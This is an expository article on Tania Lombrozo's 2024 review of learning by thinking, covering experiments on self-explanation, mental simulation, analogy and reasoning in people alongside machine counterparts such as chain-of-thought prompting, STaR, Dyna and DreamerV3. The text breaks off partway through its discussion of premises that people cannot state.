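# Tania Lombrozo's "Learning by Thinking in Natural and Artificial Minds"

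## The 2024 paper and the puzzle it addresses

*Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* is a 2024 review article in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asks how people, and now AI systems, can learn something new without taking in new information. It appeared online on 18 September 2024 and in the November issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (volume 28, issue 11, pages 1011 to 1022). Lombrozo, the sole author, gathers existing studies of people and machines, argues that they show the same phenomenon, and proposes an explanation of how it is possible.

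Lombrozo is a professor at Princeton who studies why people want explanations, which ones they prefer, and how explaining helps the person who does it. She co-directs the university's Natural and Artificial Minds initiative with the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. The initiative's opening was scheduled for eight days after the paper went online, according to Princeton University's invitation, *Natural and Artificial Minds Launch Event*.

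### Learning without new input

Most research on learning concerns learning from observation, in which the learner receives new information through the senses and adjusts its beliefs. Observation here includes reading a textbook or asking an expert. Learning by thinking (LbT) means gaining new knowledge or a new ability through mental processes, without new information from outside. A driver who works out how to get round an obstacle by picturing the manoeuvre learns in this way, as does a writer who discovers something while trying to explain her own ideas.

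Psychologists rarely meet the condition of "no new information" perfectly. Lombrozo's 2019 book chapter, *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, describes the usual design. Everyone sees the same material and answers the same test questions. Half explain the material to themselves, without feedback, and the other half do something about as demanding, such as describing it. If the explainers do better, researchers attribute the difference to the thinking. But Lombrozo points out that a request to explain also gives people information, because it hints that there is something to find. She and her colleagues have run versions that try to give both groups the same hint, and the benefit of explaining does not seem to come from the hint.

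The 2024 paper opens with an example of GPT-4 correcting its own answer. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes its answers by predicting one piece of text at a time. In Lombrozo's example, a user asks whether 420 is 60% of 700. GPT-4 first says no. It then calculates 60% of 700, writes 0.60 × 700 = 420, and changes its answer to yes without being told that the first answer was wrong.

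An LLM holds information in its weights and in its context, and only the context changed during the exchange. The weights are the numbers adjusted in training, and they contain whatever GPT-4 learned about percentages. The context is the text available to the model during one task, including what it has written so far. When GPT-4 wrote its denial, the context held little more than the question, but by the last line it also held a multiplication. Researchers call intermediate steps like these a chain of thought, and getting a model to write them, by example or by instruction, is called chain-of-thought prompting.

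A single transcript of GPT-4 calculating a percentage is thin evidence for any general claim, but it works well as an illustration because every step is visible. Whether GPT-4 learned anything depends on what counts as learning. Its weights did not change, so a user who started a new conversation might have got the same wrong answer. Lombrozo uses "learning" broadly, counting the answer to a mathematical problem as new knowledge whether or not it lasts. She also includes systems that train on their own chains of thought, and their weights do change. Reaching an answer in one conversation and changing through training are rather different achievements, and it helps to distinguish them when reading the evidence on machines.

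### The puzzle

The learner has only what was already in its mind, yet it ends with knowledge or an ability that it lacked before. Both claims seem true of GPT-4 and the percentage, but it is hard to see how they can be true together. GPT-4 got the question wrong, which suggests that it didn't know the answer all along.

Lombrozo divides the puzzle into three questions. How can thinking be enough for learning? Why should its output be knowledge rather than just a new opinion? And why would a learner need to learn this way if it could have drawn every conclusion as soon as it had the premises?

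She also sorts the cases by what the thinking does. Corrective learning is noticing a flaw in an existing representation, as when someone starts to explain how a zip works and finds that they can't. GPT-4's reversal is also corrective. Generative learning is building a new representation, such as a general rule that covers a set of examples.

The second part of the puzzle arises because "learn", in what philosophers call its factive sense, implies truth. Nobody can learn that 420 is half of 700, because it isn't. If GPT-4 had started with the right answer and reasoned its way to the wrong one, it would have changed its output by thinking without learning anything. An account of LbT therefore has to explain how thinking produces new conclusions and give some reason to expect that those conclusions will tend to be true.

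Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) have a still stricter standard for learning. *Learning Ex Nihilo* describes an agent that learns "from nothing" by deductive and inductive reasoning that a machine can check. In their view, the agent has learned something only if it believes it, can give a cogent justification for it, and is right. They say most of what AI researchers call learning, including deep learning, fails that test. Despite the title, their learner still uses observations. In their main example, a dinner guest infers from the bubbles and the name on the bottle that the liquid in his glass is expensive Champagne. Lombrozo's definition restricts input more than theirs does but requires less justification.

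### From Galileo to GPT-4

Philosophers of science discussed the puzzle long before language models existed. In 1964, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked how a thought experiment could produce new knowledge while "relying exclusively upon familiar data". Lombrozo proposed much the same question to the James S. McDonnell Foundation (JSMF), which gave her $600,000 to study it. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates the award to 2011 and the funding to 2012 through 2020. JSMF's record of the grant, *Knowledge from nowhere*, starts with Galileo and Einstein, who reached their conclusions without new data or informants. It then discusses everyday explaining, simulation and analogy, and mentions AI only at the end, as a field that might benefit. The 2024 paper reuses the grant's title in the heading of its first section, "The paradox of knowledge from nowhere".

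In between, Lombrozo (2017) discussed the idea in *Learning By Thinking*, a conversation for the website Edge. She said that when you explain something and gain insight without feedback, you have "rearranged what was already in your head". Early in her career, she had thought that explaining might be how people approximate Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift a belief. By 2017 she was moving away from that view, partly because some experiments suggested that people who explain end up further from the Bayesian answer than people who don't. Those results bear on whether explaining leads people to the truth. She thought humans were still the best learners known, "although perhaps not for much longer", and that research on human explanation might improve AI. Her 2024 paper opens with an example from AI.

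The 2019 chapter is the most careful of these earlier statements, and it discusses a dispute about what thought experiments are. Galileo's argument about falling bodies is the standard example. If heavy things fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Because the assumption leads to a contradiction, Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same rate.

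The philosopher John Norton thinks the thought experiment about the stones is an argument with picturesque details. Without the stones, it still has premises and a conclusion, and the conclusion has only as much support as the premises give it. Tamar Gendler, also a philosopher, thinks that restating it this way loses some of the justification, because imagining the stones draws on knowledge of the physical world that the thinker has never put into words and so could not offer as a premise.

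Lombrozo separates three questions that this dispute tends to run together, and she asks them of LbT in general.

When someone learns by thinking, it is possible to write down an argument that reaches the same conclusion. For example, people who explain tend to prefer simple explanations that cover many cases, and a written argument would include that preference as a premise or a rule of inference. This is a modest claim, since Lombrozo counts anything with premises, conclusions and rules for getting from one to the other as an argument.

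Lombrozo argues that in this case the same person, in the same circumstances, could not have reached the answer by explicit argument, and she has data to support this. In a 1999 experiment, Schwartz and Black asked people to imagine a narrow and a wide cylindrical cup of equal height, with water at the same level in both, and to say which they would have to tilt further before it poured. Only 18.8% correctly chose the narrow one. But when people closed their eyes and tilted the cups until the imaginary water would run out, every one of them tilted the narrow cup further. Holding a cup might count as sensory input, but in a follow-up people only pictured the movement, and they still did better than people who simply gave a judgment. Someone with a pencil and some geometry could derive the answer, but the experiment supports the claim that most of these people could not reach it verbally at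 that moment and could reach it through imagination.

The third question is whether a conclusion reached by thinking has the same standing as the conclusion of the matching argument. Norton says it does, and Gendler disagrees. Lombrozo sides with Gendler, though more tentatively and for her own reason, which is that a habit of thinking can be worth having even when its immediate results are false. She borrows an example from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner who always favours the simplest hypothesis reaches the truth with fewer changes of mind. This holds even if simple hypotheses are no more likely to be true, and many of the learner's beliefs along the way will be wrong.

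Norton could apparently accept all of that, because a defender of the argument view only has to say whether a particular conclusion has support today, not whether a practice pays off in the long run. Lombrozo also concedes that she has not shown LbT to be even likely to have good effects, since each process has its own built-in preferences and would need its own defence. The second "no" is the stronger result, and it offers a modest answer to the puzzle, which is that thinking can make information available to processes, such as verbal reasoning, that could not use it before.

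### Karmiloff-Smith and the human case

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who trained in Jean Piaget's laboratory in Geneva, had reached a similar idea decades earlier by watching children. She called it representational redescription. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) defines it as a hypothesised process by which information *in* a mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge *to* that mind.

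Thomas and Johnson (2025), in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivisim*, describe the experiments behind it. In one, children balanced wooden blocks on a thin metal bar, and some of the blocks were heavier at one end. Four- and five-year-olds balanced them by feel. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse in some respects because they had acquired a theory that things balance in the middle, and they kept starting there. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider the weight and could say why. In another study, Karmiloff-Smith asked eight children aged four to six to draw a man with two heads. Seven of them laboriously drew two whole bodies, because they could not yet break their routine for drawing a man into separate parts.

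Her scheme has four levels, which Lombrozo sets out in a box near the end of the paper:

| Level | Form of the knowledge |
|---|---|
| I | Implicit in a procedure, which the child can only carry out |
| E1 | Available to the rest of the system as data, but not conscious |
| E2 | Open to conscious access |
| E3 | In a general code that supports verbal report |

Karmiloff-Smith eventually dropped the phases and levels of her first full model, from 1986, so the specific stages matter less than the overall direction of change. She also held that success drives the process. A child redescribes what it has already mastered, and may perform worse for a while as a result.

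Karmiloff-Smith suspected that only humans redescribe their own knowledge, and wrote of a "specifically human capacity to enrich itself from within". Lombrozo treats redescription as a matter of degree, in which rats might reach E1 and some primates might go further without reaching E3. Karmiloff-Smith judged that the neural networks of the time did not redescribe what they knew. James McClelland, who built some of them, showed in 1987 that a simple network could reproduce the stages by which children learn to judge a balance scale. McClelland (2021) recalls in *Representational Redescription* that she told him afterwards that he had dealt with the implicit part and missed the redescription. She objected that such a network has knowledge in its connections but can do nothing with it except run it. Shultz (1994), in *The challenge of representational redescription*, replied that she underestimated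 how much redescribing some existing models already did.

McClelland himself still largely agreed with her in 2021, although by then his former student Andrew Lampinen had built a system in which one pattern of activity sets the connection strengths of a second network. Another network can transform that pattern, turning a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it. But Lampinen had arranged the transformation. Unlike a child, the network did not start it on its own.

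This history explains why the machine cases matter so much to Lombrozo's paper. If an LLM can improve on its own first answer by writing out what its weights already support, then at least some enrichment from within is not specifically human. But the percentage example falls well short of Karmiloff-Smith's process, which begins with mastery. The example began with an error, a user's question prompted it, and it didn't change the weights. Lombrozo herself is cautious, saying that redescription offers a basis for LbT and that future AI might achieve it.

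### What the paper does and does not claim

Lombrozo discusses four processes as illustrations: explanation, simulation, analogy and reasoning. The list could also include imagination, and explanation could be split into several kinds. She does not expect each process to have its own mental mechanism, since they all probably draw on shared systems of memory and attention.

Lombrozo writes that the mechanisms behind learning by thinking "surely differ" between people and machines, and allows that LLMs may only mimic human reasoning. She defends a more abstract parallel, that both have limited resources and both reach more reliable conclusions when they first put what they already have into another form. This parallel is fairly easy to defend but rather hard to test, because a person and a language model could both benefit from writing out the steps, but for unrelated reasons.

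## Learning through explanation, simulation and analogy

Explanation has more experimental evidence behind it than simulation or analogy, and much of that evidence comes from Lombrozo's own group. Psychologists have also tried hardest in studies of explanation to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the material people are thinking about.

### Explaining to oneself

In the 1980s the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked eight college students to study three worked examples from a physics textbook and explain aloud whatever they understood. Four of the students later averaged 82% on the problems at the end of the chapter, and the other four averaged 46%. The more successful students had produced an average of 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the others. Chi and Bassok (1988) reported in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations* that the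 successful students also gave better explanations, which tied the steps of an example to principles in the text. These students were also better at noticing when they had failed to understand something, which usually led them to explain more. The less successful students reread the examples to find one they could copy.

Comparing eight students grouped by their scores can't show that explaining caused the difference, since able students may simply explain more. So in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted fourteen eighth-graders to explain aloud each of 101 sentences about the human circulatory system, while ten others read the passage twice. The explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the others' by 22. On the harder questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

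One of those questions asked why a hole in the septum, the wall that divides the heart, would make oxygen distribution less efficient. The passage never gives the septum's purpose, but one student worked it out while explaining, and said it was there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up".

The second reading was supposed to equalise study time, but explainers still spent an average of two hours and five minutes on the passage, compared with an hour and six minutes for the others. The experimenters also asked the explainers about the function of a part of the system at 22 points in the text. The study is decent evidence that explaining helps students learn, but weaker evidence that the thinking alone caused the improvement.

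About a quarter of the explanations were wrong, but the pattern of results stayed the same when Chi and colleagues excluded them. They suggest that putting a mistaken idea into words makes it easier to notice when a later sentence contradicts it. One boy had said before reading that blood goes from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he reached the sentence about blood returning to the heart, he explained that it had to be pumped a second time. On this account, the textbook supplies the correction, so the learning comes partly from observation.

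Lombrozo's 2019 chapter describes an experiment without a textbook, which she ran with Caren Walker and others. Children aged three to five watched a block make a toy play music. A second block also made it play but was a different colour, and a third was the same colour as the first but did nothing. The experimenter then revealed a red pin inside the first block and asked which of the others was likely to have one. Children who had explained what each block did chose the second block more often than children who had only reported it. This was true even of children whose explanations were no help, such as "because it's purple". Chi's account doesn't cover this case, because nobody contradicted the children. Lombrozo suggests that explaining prompts comparison and abstraction, which can help even when the explanation is wrong.

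### The eight robots

Williams and Lombrozo (2010) ran a better-controlled test with adults in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*. They showed people eight robots from an imaginary planet, four "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape was an obvious rule that misclassified two robots. Foot shape was a perfect rule, because all the glorps' feet were pointy at the bottom and all the drents' were flat, but it was hard to see because no two robots had the same feet.

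In the first experiment, half the participants typed an explanation of why each robot might belong to its category, and the other half typed a description of it. Two further experiments compared explaining with thinking aloud and with free study.

| Comparison group's task | Explainers who found the foot rule | Comparison group who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
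| Thinking aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studying freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

In the first experiment, each robot stayed on the screen for 50 seconds no matter what people typed, and everyone had the same sheet showing all eight robots. Since the two groups had the same evidence, the difference in what they learned must come from how they used it.

The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, but they tended to name the particular shape, such as a triangle, while explainers were more likely to use a general word such as "pointy". Describers also remembered most of the robots better.

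Williams and Lombrozo asked people in the third experiment how likely it was that a single feature could sort all the robots, to check whether the request to explain had worked as a hint. Explainers put it at 38% on average and the free-study group at 42%, which is not a significant difference. The advantage over free study may have been smaller because 23 of the 60 people in that group said they had been trying to explain anyway.

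Explaining was no guarantee of success, though. In all three experiments most of the explainers missed the foot rule.

Williams and Lombrozo think that explaining something means showing how it fits a general pattern. Someone explaining the robots therefore has a reason to look beyond body shape, which doesn't account for two of them. Looking for a general pattern can also slow learning when the real pattern has exceptions. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* later separated coming up with a hypothesis from judging it against the evidence, and found that explaining helps people come up with the right one.

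### The illusion of explanatory depth

The robot experiments concern generative learning. Lombrozo's main example of corrective learning through explanation is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, and their ratings of those four fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

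In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that after trying to explain how a zip works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. They had asked people to rate their understanding again, including of things they had not explained. The natural interpretation, that trying to explain a zip shows people the gaps in what they know about zips, does not by itself account for the lower ratings for snow. Two of the three experiments included a group that explained nothing, an important check because people often give lower ratings the second time anyway.

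Thinking about zips doesn't reveal gaps in people's knowledge of snow, so when it lowers their confidence about snow as well, at least part of the effect seems to be a general loss of confidence. That doesn't fit well with the idea of corrective learning. It could still count as learning if people were overconfident about snow too, but they would have learned something about themselves.

### Machines that predict explanations

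The main machine example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Tell Me Why!* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained simulated agents to pick the odd one out among several objects, such as the only one of its colour. Some agents also learned to predict a sentence explaining why a choice was right or wrong. Lombrozo reports that these agents did better on tasks that depended on relations and causes, relied less on whichever feature was easiest to learn, and generalised better when several features had always occurred together in training.

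This is not pure LbT, because the researchers supplied the explanations. When they gave the agent an explanation that mentioned colour, they were telling it that colour matters. An agent trained without the explanations had less information, as if Williams and Lombrozo had told only half their participants about the feet. Their robot experiment is convincing because both groups had the same information.

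In a more useful comparison from the same work, agents that had to predict the explanations also outperformed agents that received them as input. Both kinds had access to explanations, so the advantage seems to come from having to produce them. This is a real similarity to the human results, though narrower than the claim that machines learn by explaining. Lombrozo claims only that AI researchers have used self-explanations in "somewhat analogous ways".

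Explanation-based learning, an older method from the 1980s that she mentions, is closer to pure LbT. A program starts with a theory of some subject. Given one example of a cup, it proves from the theory that the object is a cup: a flat bottom makes it stable, a handle and low weight make it liftable, and so on. It then keeps the properties that the proof used and drops the rest, such as the colour. The resulting rule follows from the theory, and the example only guides the program to it. But the program needs a theory good enough to prove things from, which the people looking at glorps did not have.

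More recent work has removed the outside explainer in another way. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out inferences from its training documents, such as the same relation stated in reverse, and then trained it on both the documents and the inferences. It generalised better than a model trained on the documents alone. This is much stronger evidence of learning by thinking than the 2022 result, because the inferences came from information the system already had.

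### Simulation in people

When three interlocking gears sit in a row and the left one turns clockwise, most people work out which way the right one turns by picturing the movement. The middle gear goes anticlockwise, so the right one goes clockwise. Someone who tries longer rows may notice that every second gear turns the same way, and can then count the gears instead of picturing them move.

Galileo's falling stones are a grander example, and here the contradiction is easier to inspect with the numbers that Galileo himself used.

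1. Heavier bodies fall faster. Suppose that a large stone falls at speed 8 and a small one at speed 4.
2. A slower body tied to a faster one holds it back. The tied pair must therefore fall at less than 8.
3. The tied pair is itself a body, and it weighs more than the large stone. By the first assumption, it must fall at more than 8.

No speed is both less and more than 8, so Galileo gives up the first assumption. If speed doesn't depend on weight, the two stones fall side by side, neither holds the other back, and the pair falls at the same speed as each stone alone. (In air, shape and density still matter.)

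A follower of Aristotle could try to save the first assumption by saying that two tied stones are not quite one body, or that their speed depends on how tightly the string binds them. As Lombrozo explains it, the unspoken knowledge Gendler has in mind includes commitments about which properties are physically determined. It is hard to picture the stones and still believe that their speed depends on whether someone counts them as one thing. The contradiction itself is simple arithmetic and needs no imagery. If simulation contributes anything, it is probably by persuading people to accept the second and third steps.

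Igor Bascandziev (2024) looked for the same sort of conflict in ordinary people. Many people intuitively think that a moving object is kept going by an internal force, or impetus, that gradually runs out. Physics since Newton holds that an object keeps moving unless something acts on it. Bascandziev gave participants some thought experiments that he expected to draw out Newtonian intuitions and others that he expected to favor impetus. Many participants gave inconsistent answers, and on a later assessment they were less likely to endorse impetus judgments. Lombrozo says this was "presumably" because they noticed the conflict and tried to resolve it. Galileo's reader goes through a similar process, but Galileo points out the contradiction.

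Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues (2017) used eye tracking to observe mental simulation. They recorded people's eye movements while those people watched one ball hit another and judged whether the collision had caused the second ball to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so. People looked along the path that the second ball would have taken without the collision. That path never appeared on the screen, so they must have constructed it mentally. The more certain they were that the outcome would have been different without the collision, the more strongly they said that the first ball was the cause. The results are also evidence against theories in which people judge causes only from what actually happened.

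### Practising inside a model

Machines can also learn from imagined events, and this parallel is closer than the one for explanation. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is an early example. A Dyna agent learns from each reward and builds a model of what each action leads to. Between real steps, it picks situations it has met before, uses the model to predict what an action would do there, and learns from the prediction as it would from a real outcome.

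Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto describes an agent learning to get through a small maze. Without imagined steps, the agent takes about 25 runs to find a nearly optimal route. With five imagined steps for every real one, it takes about five runs, and with 50 it takes about three. The imagined steps add no information about the maze, so this is a fair machine counterpart to the robot experiment.

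Dyna's maze had a few dozen squares. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, applies the same idea to video games and simulated robots. It compresses what it observes into a code, learns to predict how the code and the reward will change after each action, and trains its rule for choosing actions on imagined sequences. It handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first system to learn from scratch, without human demonstrations, to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft*, which takes a long series of steps such as gathering wood and making tools.

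DreamerV3 keeps collecting new data from the game, so only its imagined practice is LbT. Its successor, Dreamer 4, also from 2025, obtained diamonds with recorded play as its only data from the game, and practised entirely inside its own model.

Lombrozo compares this kind of training to a person running a mental simulation from an intuitive theory and learning from the result. The comparison works well for generative learning, since old information yields new "data" in both cases, but less well for corrective learning. Bascandziev's participants seem to have found a fault in their ideas about motion by comparing two simulations. Dyna and DreamerV3 do not check their models for contradictions in this way. If the model is wrong, the agent keeps training on the error until real experience corrects it.

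### Analogy and comparison

Charles Darwin used an analogy with selective breeding while developing his theory of natural selection. Domestic animals vary by accident, and breeders choose which ones reproduce. Darwin inferred that accidental variation might arise in the wild too, where the struggle to survive would determine which organisms reproduced. Lombrozo counts this as learning by thinking because Darwin already knew a lot about both breeding and wild species, so he could get the new idea from the comparison itself.

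Most experiments on analogy do not meet that standard, because the experimenter supplies the analogy. A participant who reads a helpful story and then solves a problem has learned partly from the story. In the better studies, everyone reads the same story, but only some people are asked to use it. In a well-known 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Participants had already read about a general who splits his army into small groups that converge on a fortress along different roads. Most of those told that a story might help found the matching solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about a fifth did so without the hint. But people also learn from the hint that the story is relevant, so even this study falls a little short of pure LbT.

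Prompting people to compare avoids some of that difficulty. In one study that Lombrozo cites, people who listed the similarities and differences between two groups of robots were more likely than a control group to discover a subtle rule that distinguished the groups. In another, students given more cues to compare sample math solutions were less likely to choose a method based on a word problem's topic. The robot study also found that explaining leads people to compare, so explanation and comparison are probably not fully separate processes.

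The machine example of learning by analogy is analogical prompting, which Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023). The user gives an LLM a problem and asks it to recall a few relevant but different problems, describe each one and explain its solution before attempting the original. Three to five examples worked best. The LLM produces the examples itself, so in this respect the procedure is a purer case of learning by thinking than most of the human experiments.

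The method beat the standard alternatives in mathematics, code generation and other reasoning tasks, though Lombrozo notes that the gains were not always large. With GPT-3.5, the gain over asking the model to think step by step was about two percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and about three on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Lombrozo thinks the method may combine the benefits of analogy and explanation, but that it remains unclear whether the model does anything like what people do when they compare cases.

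Later work gives a reason to doubt that models reason by analogy when prompted to generate relevant examples. In *Relevant or Random*, Chengwei Qin and colleagues (2024) asked models to generate irrelevant examples instead. On some tasks these helped as much or more, and on the math benchmark GSM8K, random examples about biology raised performance by 4%. The correctness of the examples mattered most. An analogy depends on the right kind of resemblance, as Darwin's did between breeding and natural selection, so a model that does better at arithmetic after writing about biology is probably not using one.

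## Reasoning, chain of thought and Lombrozo's answer to the puzzle

A driver can know that today is Wednesday and that a campus parking lot is off limits on Wednesdays without concluding that the lot is off limits today. Lombrozo uses this example to show that even a trivial deduction takes some thinking, because the driver has to attend to both facts at once and combine them.

Lombrozo also gives a harder example. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that your neighbour Sarah loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah. That means everyone loves someone, so by the same rule everyone loves everyone, including Trump and Harris. Each step is easy, but few people would see the conclusion straight away, probably because they have to apply the rule again to something they have only just worked out.

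### Judging one's own arguments

Reasoning can also correct mistakes. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave 237 people five short logic problems and asked them to justify their answers. The researchers then showed them the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant. For one problem, the argument was really the participant's own, and the researchers pretended that the participant had given a different answer. When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 66% of those who had argued for a wrong answer rejected their own argument, compared with 41% of those who had argued for the right one. In a second experiment, the figures were 69% and 43%.

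The trick also made bad arguments easier to reject, because the researchers told people who had answered wrongly that they had chosen the right answer, and they could reject their argument just by sticking with that answer. But people who had answered correctly were told they had chosen a wrong answer, and sticking with it would have led them to reject a good argument. The tendency to stick with a supposed earlier answer therefore can't explain why people rejected bad arguments about 25 percentage points more often than good ones.

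In the second experiment, people gave a quick answer first and could change it while they wrote their argument. Only 23 of 164 did, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so thinking for longer wasn't enough to improve their answers. People judged the same argument more accurately when they believed it was someone else's.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models a few sample questions with answers before asking a new one. In one sample, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also gives the working: two cans of three make six, and five plus six is 11. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys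 six more. The model wrongly answered 27 after the ordinary prompt, but after the chain-of-thought prompt it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. Both scores are low by present standards, but the gain was very large for a change in the prompt alone. Much smaller models mostly gained nothing or got worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. The method also helped little on problems that needed only one step. On the easiest set, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without it.

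Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered, using another Google model, LaMDA:

| What the sample answers contained | LaMDA's score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning in words, then the answer | 14.3% |

The dots gave LaMDA extra computation with no content, and they didn't improve its performance. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the worked examples probably did more than activate relevant knowledge. LaMDA did better only when the reasoning steps were in its context before it answered.

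Worked examples give a model some information about method, so prompting with them is not quite pure learning by thinking. An instruction to think step by step is a better case because it contains no solutions, although it may still hint that the question needs working out.

### Why the steps help

Lombrozo explains part of the effect with an account from *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023). Training text tends to be local, meaning each document covers a few closely related things. A page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has learned well instead of one it has hardly seen.

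In terms of probability, the model needs to get from A to C through something in between, B:

p(C|A) = Σ_B p(C|B) p(B|A)

The sum runs over the possible values of B. The formula holds if A makes no further difference to C once B is known.

Suppose that A is heavy rain in the hills, B is a high river and C is a cancelled ferry, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Weather reports mention the rain and the river, and ferry notices mention the river and the ferry, but no document mentions both rain and ferry. After heavy rain the river is high with probability 0.9. The ferry company cancels with probability 0.8 when the river is high and 0.1 when it isn't. Chaining the two gives

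p(C=1|A=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

If a model's training text never mentions rain and ferries together, its direct answer may be the ferry company's overall cancellation rate. If the river is high half the time, that rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. The training text still contained the information needed for the better answer.

A single chain of thought covers only one case in the sum. Nine times out of ten the model writes that the river is high and arrives at 0.8. Otherwise it writes that the river is not high and arrives at 0.1, which is further off than the direct guess. Only the average over many attempts approaches 0.73, so Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten attempts in their experiments.

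They proved that chaining gives a less biased estimate when the variables form a simple chain and the training data includes only neighbouring pairs. They then trained small language models on artificial worlds, each with 100 linked yes-or-no variables, and withheld 25 pairs of variables that strongly predicted each other. When each training sample covered a small neighbourhood, the models estimated the withheld relationships better by generating other variables first, even when they had to choose those variables themselves. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Intermediate steps also didn't help much when each sample covered almost the whole world, or when the variables that appeared together had little influence on one another. The models' direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs they had often seen together.

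These experiments come closer to pure LbT than the prompting studies do, because the researchers controlled everything the models had seen. But the worlds were very simple, and Prystawski and colleagues say that their account applies less well to prompts with worked examples. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such examples as sharing a hidden sequence of subtasks with the new question, but describes the underlying mechanism as unresolved.

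In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a more general version of the idea, in which intermediate steps turn an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. For example, a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition could still find 7 × 26 by working out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. But a mistake at any step can carry through to the answer.

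### Training on one's own reasoning

A chain of thought normally leaves the weights unchanged, but a model can train on what it has written. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed the model GPT-J a few worked examples, then had it write reasoning and answers for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved version. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there, then removed the hint before training. Without these hints the process eventually stalled, because the model learned nothing from problems it couldn't solve.

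On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger. GPT-J scored 12.5 percentage points lower when trained to give answers directly.

Lombrozo presents this as a system improving by learning from its own reasoning. But the researchers used an answer key to choose which reasoning to keep, so much of the correction came from outside the system. The comparison with direct training is more useful for her argument, since both versions had access to the correct answers and only one trained on reasoning. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up without an answer key, in which models improved by relying on agreement among their answers. That is closer to pure LbT, although a model's answers can agree and still be wrong.

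### Accessibility and extraction

Lombrozo's general answer to the puzzle is that having information is different from being able to use it. Each representation has what she calls accessibility conditions, the circumstances in which a mental process can use it. Her example is numerals, where the notation affects what a person can easily do with the same number. XIV and XV both end in V, though one is even and the other is odd. In 14 and 15, the last digit shows which is even, and a person can also use the usual method of adding in columns.

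Thinking can therefore produce something new by converting old information into a more usable form, which Lombrozo calls representational extraction. The driver starts with a fact about today and a rule about Wednesdays, and reasons to the conclusion that she must avoid this lot now. She can use that conclusion to turn left, allow ten minutes for the walk back, or warn a colleague. Similarly, in the ferry example, the model can apply what it has learned about rivers and ferries once "the river is high" is in the context.

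Deduction fits this answer particularly well. The premises are easy to identify, anyone can check the rule, and true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Lombrozo admits that in explanation and simulation it is less clear what the premises are, or why these processes should lead to the truth.

### Premises that people cannot state

Lombrozo proposes that in explanation, a preference can serve as a premise. Suppose Billy has insomnia and has lost his appetite. Depression may have caused both, or they may have arisen separately. The first account involves three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained, while the second involves two causes and leaves both unexplained.

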